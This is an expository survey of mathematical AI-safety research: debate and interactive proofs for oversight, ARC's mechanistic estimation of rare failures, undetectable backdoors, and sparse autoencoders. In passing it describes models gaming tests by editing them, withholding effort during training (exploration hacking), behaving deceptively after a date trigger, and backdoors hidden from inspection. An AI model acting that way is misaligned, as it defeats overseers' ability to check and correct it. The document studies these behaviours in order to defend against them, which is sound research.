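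Their theorem covers $\varepsilon$-robust computations with $n$ bits of input, $m$ bits of output and $S$ elementary operations. The verifier reads the description of the computation once, which takes time roughly proportional to its size. After that, each check takes her about $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ oracle queries. An honest prover always convinces her, in time roughly proportional to $S$. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power, and 26 repetitions reduce this below $2^{-40}$.

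The 1/3 is the sum of the probability bounds for three ways to cheat. The prover writes the whole computation in an error-correcting code, so that two different records differ in many places. He could try to pass off an invalid record or give a false reading of a valid one, and each succeeds with probability at most 1/12. The third way is to give false answers and hope that the verifier's random checks miss them. With at least $(\ln 6)/\varepsilon$ checks, or 180 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$, they all miss with probability at most 1/6.

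Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits, with the same kind of judge as in the 2018 experiment. Each computation showed the judge many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of the judge's answers favoured a given digit. As the number of views increased from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. For the largest computations, the verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. In all these runs, a cheating prover had at most about a $2^{-40}$ chance of succeeding.

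These numbers show that the verifier does little work in the protocol, but, as acknowledged in the paper, she could have estimated the majority without a prover from a similar number of random views. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority. The experiment also can't show how common robustness is, because its 50 images were all ones for which changing an eighth of the answers to the 256 views left the output the same.

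### Checking an answer without seeing the data

Sometimes the verifier shouldn't see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights but have no right to the medical records. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge proofs are impossible in general when the check uses an oracle, even if the verifier is allowed to take longer than the computation.

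They imagine a table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns, which both parties can look up one entry at a time. The prover claims to know a row that is all zeros. About 37% of these tables have no such row. A cheating prover can then pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros, and send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if it were. The verifier can catch him only by looking up that row. So if she can't be fooled, she must also look at an honest prover's secret row. A drug company has a similar problem with a secret molecule, because an outside laboratory can't test it without a sample, which would reveal its structure.

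Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, a version of the same proof applies.

Having the oracle sign its answers avoids this problem. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The physician signs each judgment, and the prover shows that it holds signed answers supporting its conclusion without revealing them. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation, robust or not, if certain standard hash functions are secure. The method also makes checking fast. The employer now has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key.

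Signatures can therefore replace both the honest debater and the robustness assumption in scalable oversight, but they suit laboratories and databases better than human judges. Even an AI that has learned to predict a person's answers can't forge that person's signature. Somebody would have to answer and sign every question in the computation, which for the contract would mean reading all 10,000 clauses.

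### Human error, fragile arguments and training

The theorems define correctness by the human's answers, but people make systematic mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without knowing which. Bob may then overrule the human on any set of questions up to that size, so Alice can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. How useful this assumption is depends on which questions the fraction is measured over. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%.

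In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when there are no known right answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly, though he admits this "isn't amazing". This method picks roughly the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the protocol is still useful, and people's real error rate could be higher.

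The second difficulty is fragile arguments. Li and colleagues defend their restriction by saying that people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems right for a survey of scientific papers but not for a contract or a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important claims are either precise enough to prove in Lean or supported by enough independent evidence to be stable. But an argument can be fragile in one place and stable elsewhere. For example, if an AI misreads the question at the start, it doesn't matter how much evidence it then collects.

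The debate theorems describe what happens once both debaters play well, but don't show that training will teach them to. For prover-estimator debate, the proof that Bob has a good strategy uses an algorithm that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers. A model could also withhold its best arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The protocol of Li and colleagues should be easier to train, because neither debater's best strategy depends on the other's, but it still doesn't rule out exploration hacking.

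*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what else an argument for safety would need. According to UK AISI's summary, debate could supply a correct training signal if developers also had good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and some guarantee that models explore properly. Developers would also have to keep training the model while people use it. Even then, the argument covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster.

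### How debate does on the five questions

Theorists have agreed on the definitions of completeness and soundness for four decades, and even someone who doubts that a protocol works can make sense of them. The definitions specify what counts as a correct check, but not whether the procedure being checked is a good one. A perfect protocol will therefore approve a harmful contract if people would approve it after careful thought.

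The theorems match real systems unusually well because they are about the rules a model operates under, so they don't require a theory of its weights. Developers choose those rules, as cryptographers choose their ciphers, and can save and restore a model's state in practice. The oracle is less realistic. In the theory, the prover can query the same oracle as the verifier, but a real AI would usually have to predict what people would say, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

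Robustness means that the output stays correct as long as the fraction of wrong answers is below $\varepsilon$. The theorem gives no guarantee above that limit, and checking that a real task stays below it is the weakest point. Guan and colleagues could calculate $\varepsilon$ exactly because their computation was a simple majority vote. Nobody knows how to calculate it for an argument in ordinary language about whether a research plan is safe.

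These results could change how developers train models. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning already uses something like debate, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism. Experiments have also found that debate sometimes makes language-model judges more accurate. Neither the training method nor the experimental findings depend on the theorems being true, so for now the theorems are mainly useful for helping designers decide which debate rules are worth trying.

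Mathematicians can start from the problem list of The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that UK AISI runs with other backers. Some of the problems are ordinary complexity theory, such as reducing the computation the estimator needs or proving that it can't be reduced. Others require a new definition. One is to define a notion of honesty weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least produce a model's best guess when nobody can be sure of the answer. Another is to define when pieces of evidence are independent, since an AI could present one weak source in ten different forms. The list also includes proving a theorem that fragile arguments in ordinary language can be turned into stable ones, as error-correcting codes do for computations on unreliable hardware. Such a theorem would help with the contract with one harmful clause, which neither spot checks nor the stable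 forms of debate can currently handle.

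## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

Debate and interactive proofs check a model's answers one at a time. Developers also need to know how often a model will fail on inputs that nobody has checked, and some failures are too rare to appear in any test they can feasibly run. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, hopes to estimate how often these failures occur by analysing the model's weights.

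### What sampling misses

Let $p$ be the probability that a model fails on a random input. A batch of $N$ random tests includes a failure with probability at most $pN$, so a billion tests have at most a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs. For failures this rare, the share of tests that fail is a poor estimate of $p$. Its typical error is about $\sqrt{p/N}$, while the error from guessing zero is $p$, so guessing zero is more accurate whenever $p$ is below $1/N$.

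Such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a deceptively aligned model that infers the current year from what it reads, behaves well before 2032 and does something else afterwards. Testers could show it forged newspapers, but a capable model may notice details that don't fit together. They could also randomize the details, such as the president's name, hoping that some rare combination is convincing. Sampling would almost never hit that combination, but a method that examined the weights might find the neurons that check each detail and work out what happens when they all fire together.

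The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how many samples this could save. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. All three hold with probability $10^{-18}$, so finding one case by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who had discovered the three conditions and that they were independent could estimate each probability separately with a few million samples, then multiply the estimates.

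ARC wants mechanistic estimates, meaning estimates derived from the network's structure without assuming that unseen outputs resemble sampled ones.

### Presuming independence until someone finds a reason not to

Nobody can prove that every pair of events inside a large network is independent. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022 to treat these events as independent anyway and revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection.

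Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Numbers near $x$ are prime with a frequency of about $1/\ln x$. If $x$ and $x+2$ were independent, both would be prime with frequency $1/(\ln x)^2$, which predicts about 6,250 such pairs below a million. There are 8,169. The prediction is too low because $x$ and $x+2$ are either both odd or both even, and divisibility by 3, 5 and so on connects them in similar ways. Correcting for all of these connections multiplies the prediction by 1.32, to about 8,250, which is a good estimate with an explanation, though not a proof.

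The presumption can also give a very different answer from sampling on the same data. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) considers how to estimate the average, over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, of the function $\lambda(i)$, which is $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 computed values add up to 30. Sampling gives an estimate of 30/1000, or 0.03. A mechanistic estimator using the presumption treats each unchecked value as equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the unchecked values add nothing to the estimated sum, and the estimate is $30/2^{30}$, or almost zero. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average should be around 0.00003 in size, so the second estimate is far better. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the first $N$ values grows hardly faster than $\sqrt N$, much as it would for coin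 tosses.

ARC believes that when such a presumption goes badly wrong, there is always a structural reason. It calls this the no-coincidence principle, and in 2025 it stated one case as a precise conjecture. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that turn strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits. Such a circuit is special if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, about $2^n$ of these inputs would give such an output, and the chance that none did would be about $e^{-2^n}$, so a special circuit is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The no-coincidence conjecture says that some fast checker accepts a short explanation for every special circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The explanation needn't be a proof, since the checker may also accept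 explanations for circuits in the other 1% that aren't special.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, applies the same idea to estimation. Write $M_\theta(c, x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ selects a question about the network and $x$ is a random input. For every architecture, the principle says, there is a mechanistic estimator $G$, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation $\pi$, of about the same length as the weights, such that

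$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and $G$ may take about as long as running those samples. The question $c$ is random because $\pi$ could contain the answer if there were only one question.

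ARC defends the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A rough calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. The difference might arise because several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case $\pi$ can identify the shared inputs. It might also be a coincidence, if only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of their 1,024 cases. Then $\pi$ only needs to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases, which takes less computation than running 10,000 samples.

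*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, including random 3SAT formulas and the permanent, a relative of the determinant. None of these problems involves learned parameters.

### From one unit to many layers

The simplest example is one ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applied to a standard normal input $Z$. Its mean is

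$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

The variance of the output is $\frac12 - \frac1{2\pi} \approx 0.341$, so the average of $N$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.341/N}$. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 3,400 samples, while the integral gives the exact mean without sampling.

The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of two such units with independent inputs, and let $a-b$ be the input to another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If the difference were normal, the average output would be $\sqrt{0.682} \times 0.399 \approx 0.329$, but the exact average is $1/(2\sqrt\pi) \approx 0.282$.

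Cumulants measure this departure from normality. The first two are the mean and the variance. The third measures lopsidedness and the fourth measures the weight of the tails. For a normal distribution, the third and all higher cumulants are zero. The fourth cumulant of $a-b$ is 0.559, and including it lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which is closer to the true value but still inaccurate. If we replace the two inputs with 256, add half and subtract half, and rescale the total to keep the variance the same, the fourth cumulant becomes 128 times smaller, because a sum of many independent quantities is nearly normal. The correction is then only about 0.0001. This is why the method works best on wide networks.

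Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in their 2022 paper, does this calculation for a whole network without running it on any input. It starts with the known input distribution and tracks all cumulants up to some order $K$, including joint ones such as the covariance of two neurons. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes them by an exact rule. For the third order, the rule is

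$$\kappa'_{ijk} = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa_{abc}.$$

The algorithm handles each ReLU by writing it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to normal distributions. A formula then gives the new cumulants in terms of the old ones, and the algorithm drops the formula's smaller terms. It repeats these two operations for each layer and returns the mean at the end.

The covariance of two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt n$ in a network of width $n$, so its higher powers quickly become negligible and the terms containing them can safely be dropped. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the terms with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped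 falling with width.

### The result of May 2026

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. They draw the weights at random and keep them fixed, and the estimator has to predict that particular network's average output. For a fixed number of layers, they prove that it can reach a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$, averaged over the choice of weights, in time

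$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \quad\text{compared with}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ for sampling.}$$

The method is therefore faster by a factor of the width, up to constants. The theorem requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most about $1/n^2$, because at lower accuracy the method has less of an advantage. The theorem also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend.

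Their tests did use ReLU. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

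To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, which made the network's average output a combination of small probabilities. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for probabilities below about one in 6,000. Cumulant propagation can go lower because it calculates the tail of a distribution from the distribution's shape, without needing an example from the tail. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times below that threshold, and it still beat the alternatives at nearly 10,000 times below it.

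Because the estimates are differentiable, developers could also run gradient descent on them. A rare disaster could then influence training even if it never occurred. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, though ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

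### A contest that sampling did well in

ARC then offered prizes for better methods in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). ARC allowed any technique but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers and width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

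The shape of the networks helps explain this. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with $L$ layers of width $n$, using cumulants up to order $K$ gives an error of at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. The ratio $L/n$ was 1/64 in their four-layer tests but 1/8 in Phase 1, which makes the bound 512 times larger for $K=3$. The organizers returned to 1/64 for Phase 2, with 16 layers and width 1,024, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

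*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes how the samplers improved. Several ran the network on 66,048 directions taken from Kerdock codes, which spread points very evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. One contestant proved that, for an idealized network of infinite width, no fixed set of that many points with non-negative weights could reduce the error measure by more than about 0.02%. The team Puffi added compressed fourth-order cumulants to cumulant propagation, which cut the error of the third-order method by 77%, but the error was still about eight times that of Kerdock sampling. The survey covers only published methods. Its first version mentions a contestant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

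Entries that combined analytic estimates with sampling also did well. Puffi's main entry used an analytic estimate at the ninth layer to correct its samples, which lowered the final error by 17.6%. A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined 75% covariance propagation with 25% sampling and reported an improvement of about 25% over its baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October, with the winners due in mid-November.

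This is evidence against ARC's expectation for deep networks, at least with current methods. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the depth and lets the width grow. A developer using a mixture of mechanistic estimation and sampling also doesn't need to care which part is mechanistic, as long as the sampled part doesn't depend on a model behaving the same way when unobserved.

### Trained networks

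Every network starts out random, so ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. Training makes some high-order cumulants far more important than they would be by chance, and the estimator needs extra information about which ones to track.

Even tiny trained networks have been difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of them with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it failed to do the same for one with 432 after substantial effort.

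Hilton and Gabriel Wu had earlier tried to estimate how often language models with one to four layers would make a particular rare word their top choice for the next word, which they counted as a "catastrophe". They picked words for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their best method that used the model's internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects for the bias. They also found that a normal distribution fitted to the activations described the tails badly, and the tails determine how often rare events happen.

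*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's view and shows which parts of the plan are ready for mathematicians. Finding an estimator for a new random architecture is a bounded technical problem, and the author would happily hand such problems to academics. Handling real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, used to look unapproachable. It is now a series of bounded questions, though ARC has hardly worked on them. How to turn a network's learned structure into advice is much less clear. ARC has no non-trivial example that it fully understands, and the author says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". What behaviour to train for is also an open question, which ARC has neglected.

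Mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, doesn't yet have even a conjecture. For example, a coding agent's programs might usually pass their tests because the code works, but one day pass because the agent has edited the tests. The score is the same, but a detector that modeled the usual mechanism would flag that a different one had produced it. This would help against both reward hacking and deceptive alignment. But nobody has defined mathematically what it means for two good outputs to have the same reason, and ARC has mostly set the problem aside.

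### Obfuscated networks and the case for watching training

Cryptographers study ways to rewrite a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Most of them believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

This is a serious obstacle to finding a hidden trigger in finished weights. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator, a fast function that stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. Take a harmless program, fix a string $y$ of $2n$ bits, and add a rule that makes the program misbehave on any input $x$ with $G(x) = y$. If $y$ is chosen at random, then almost certainly no input satisfies the rule, since $G$ has at most $2^n$ outputs and there are $2^{2n}$ strings. The modified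 program then behaves exactly like the original, and no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Now suppose an attacker picks a secret $s$ and sets $y = G(s)$. The input $s$ triggers the bad behaviour, but no fast algorithm can distinguish this $y$ from a random one. The obfuscated program with a working trigger is therefore also indistinguishable from the obfuscated original.

A neural network can carry out any such program. Researchers have also shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model will find.

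ARC proposes observing training as it happens, since someone who saw the attacker compute $y$ from $s$ would know the trigger. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm receives the same random seeds as the training algorithm and builds the explanation $\pi$ while the network learns. This may take about as long as training, which might double the cost, but ARC considers that a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. The approach wouldn't help a company that downloads somebody else's finished weights. It also depends on recognising structure as it forms, and there is still no good example of this.

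### Objections to the plan

Some of the most detailed criticism has come from a former ARC researcher, who doubts that explanations can cover the facts they need to. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which can't be derived from first principles, so the estimator has to take it as a given fact about the data. But if the estimator can take facts as given without explanation, one of them might be "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and a deceptive model would go undetected.

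ARC now lets the estimator learn facts about the inputs by sampling, but requires it to derive the network's behaviour from the weights. Training has optimized the weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nobody has optimized facts about the world for that purpose. ARC also prefers simple facts, which counts against assuming "this model always behaves well", a claim about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable answer, but ARC hasn't yet tested it on a network trained on real data.

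Another objection is that an explanation of limited length could leave out deception, which might be a small part of a huge network and contribute almost nothing to its training score. ARC used to think it would have to choose which behaviour to explain. It now hopes for a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned, and expects to handle unstructured details with extra computing time. That removes the need to choose, but such an explanation would be far more ambitious than anything ARC has built so far.

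Even a good estimator might be too imprecise. If its error is one in a million, it can't be used to distinguish a model that never causes a catastrophe from one that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses. The rare-event tests in May are encouraging because the relative error stayed small, but they used random networks.

### The search for a formal definition of "mechanistic"

The matching sampling principle still contains one word without a formal definition. ARC spent about six months on a conjecture that might have made the definition unnecessary. Sampling's squared error after $N$ samples is proportional to $1/N$, and the sum

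$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots$$

grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always improves on this enough to make the total finite. If so, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, a purely formal goal, and hoped that the results would be mechanistic.

In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries, and very probably the main version as well. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. The proposed test had another weakness, because some improved forms of sampling also pass it without being mechanistic.

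ARC had put about a person-year into the conjecture and was about to publish when the counterexample arrived. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling a formal problem like this one. They have since moved effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

### How mechanistic estimation does on the five questions

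The definitions of average output and squared error are uncontroversial, as is the comparison with sampling. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts as "mechanistic" to guide their work, but the term has no formal definition, so an outside critic would have trouble using it to refute them. A practical plan also needs a definition of catastrophe that a program can apply, and a capable model might find ways to fool that program.

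The May theorem assumes that a network's weights are independent and random. This assumption is easy to check, but it stops being true once training begins, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a deployed model. For small trained networks, researchers can check an estimate against a very large sample, as Wu and colleagues did with 17 billion inputs per network. The failures that matter most are too rare to sample, so researchers would have to trust an estimator because it had worked on more frequent failures.

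The theorem also bounds only the average error over random networks, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. This becomes a problem if a model is trained to lower the estimate, because training would push it towards any weights for which the estimate was too low.

If the plan worked, it would change how companies train models more than almost any other result in this field, since they could train against failures they had never seen. For now, the results wouldn't change how anyone trains or deploys a model. Wu and colleagues list several open problems that a mathematician could start on. Two are doing as well as sampling when the depth of a random network grows, and doing so when its width stays fixed and the required error goes to zero. Another is extending the method to weights that aren't independent. An AI may solve some of these first. It would help ARC more to find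 a small trained network whose structure someone could turn into useful advice, which requires deciding what the advice should look like.

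## Predicting what a network learns: features and generalisation

Mechanistic estimates have worked best on random networks. Trained networks are harder to estimate, because nobody can predict what structure training adds. Mathematicians have partial theories of how a network stores the concepts it uses, and of which solution training finds when many fit the data. Both theories include theorems, but most describe an idealised learner, and networks trained by gradient descent don't always behave like it.

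### Five features in two dimensions

For each input, a layer with $n$ neurons produces $n$ numbers, which define a point in $n$-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in this space. At most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but language models seem to use far more than $n$ concepts. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which the network uses directions that are only roughly perpendicular, and the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are active at once.

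Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, $f_1$ to $f_5$, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. To read a feature, project the point onto its direction. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the point is $f_1 + f_2$, and reading feature 1 gives

$$1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$$

instead of 1. The other three features are inactive, and their readings are −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zeros. So the network gets the right features at slightly wrong strengths. It does worse if features 1 and 3 are active. Their sum points along $f_2$, so the strongest reading, 0.62, belongs to a feature that isn't there.

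Elhage and colleagues saw such arrangements form in small networks trained to compress $m$ features into $n$ dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features' directions settled into opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, depending on how rare and how important the features were.

High-dimensional spaces have much more room. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A theorem from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements, gives conditions for reading the features back exactly. Let $x$ be a list of $m$ feature strengths with at most $s$ of them non-zero, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that the network stores $\Phi x$. Suppose that for some $\delta < 1/\sqrt2$, storing a list $v$ with no more than $2s$ non-zero entries never changes its squared length by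 more than a fraction $\delta$:

$$\left|\,\|\Phi v\|^2 - \|v\|^2\,\right| \le \delta\,\|v\|^2.$$

Then among all lists $z$ with $\Phi z = \Phi x$, the true one has the smallest total strength $\sum_i |z_i|$, and a computer can find it efficiently. The condition involves $2s$ entries because two candidate lists must never produce the same point, and their difference can have up to $2s$ nonzero entries. The pentagon breaks this rule, since features 1 and 3 together produce the same point as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62.

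Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once $n$ is at least a constant times $s\log(m/s)$. For a million features with at most 100 active, that is a constant times 921 dimensions.

### Recovering an unknown dictionary

The theorem assumes we know $\Phi$, but someone studying a trained network has only the stored points. They have to work out the directions and the strengths together, a problem known as dictionary learning. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a set of directions and rebuilds each point as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of those weights.

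Older theorems guarantee that the dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its entries, if few features are active at a time and they occur in sufficiently varied combinations. But real features tend to occur together. Suppose the directions for "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular, and "dog" never occurs without "animal". With the true dictionary, a dog at full strength has weights of 1 and 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. If the autoencoder replaces the "dog" direction with one halfway between the two, it can represent the same point with a single weight of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty for other animals doesn't change. The total penalty is therefore lower for the wrong dictionary, and Levine's project includes a proof that, in the two-feature case, the best solution merges the features in this way.

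*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a similar failure in language models. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. The paper also reports that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

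The open problem MAIS-03 is to determine when this method works. Suppose that the stored points are $\Phi x$ plus noise and that features occur together in a known pattern. For which sample sizes and levels of sparsity, co-occurrence and overlap between directions does every minimiser of the autoencoder's loss recover the true directions, and when does it merge them?

An answer might still not describe the autoencoders that people train. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested a companion problem with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. When no features were nested like "dog" and "animal", about eight were active at a time. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary and none merged a pair of features. In one typical setting, they used about 120 directions at a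 time, while the true description needed six. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result, although a third of those had too few directions to succeed. At best, an average of 4.6% of the features had a close match.

Nesting made little difference, so co-occurrence can't be the main cause here. Plascencia used a basic autoencoder and a single random dictionary, and newer designs may do better. But the experiment shows that low reconstruction error is no evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

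It's easier to find a direction for a single, already-named concept. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in each of several chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding this direction to the model's activations causes refusals, and removing it stops them. These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusal, which prediction alone would not show.

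Developers could also train networks whose features are easier to recover. Barez and colleagues point to work that fine-tunes a language model together with its autoencoder and forces the directions to be perpendicular, which makes each point's description unique. MAIS-04 is the problem of finding how low the task loss can go in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues under a similar constraint, that no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$. A first step is to find out whether penalising the average squared overlap reduces the largest overlap.

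### Counting the nearly perfect solutions

Large networks can reach zero training error even when the labels are random noise, so counting parameters can't explain why they do well on new examples of real data. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures how much of the parameter space fits the data nearly perfectly.

Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss at parameters $w$, so that $K = 0$ for a perfect fit. For a single parameter with $K(w) = w^2$, the values with $K \le \varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. With two parameters and the ordinary bowl $K = a^2 + b^2$, they form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. Now take $K(a,b) = a^2b^2$ on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross, and the nearly perfect ones have area

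$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is about 0.8% of the square, while the disc takes up less than one part in a million.

In general, the volume of parameters with $K \le \varepsilon$ behaves like

$$c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is its multiplicity. An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The loss $a^2b^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, so by this measure its two parameters are only as complex as one. A smaller $\lambda$ means that nearly perfect solutions are more plentiful.

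Watanabe's theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and reweights it according to how well each setting predicted the data. Let $F_n$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole model, averaged over its settings, gave to $n$ examples. If the model can represent the truth exactly and some technical conditions hold, then

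$$F_n = nS_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $nS_n$ is the score of the true distribution and the last term stays bounded in probability. The expected error on new data, measured as the divergence from the truth, is about $\lambda/n$.

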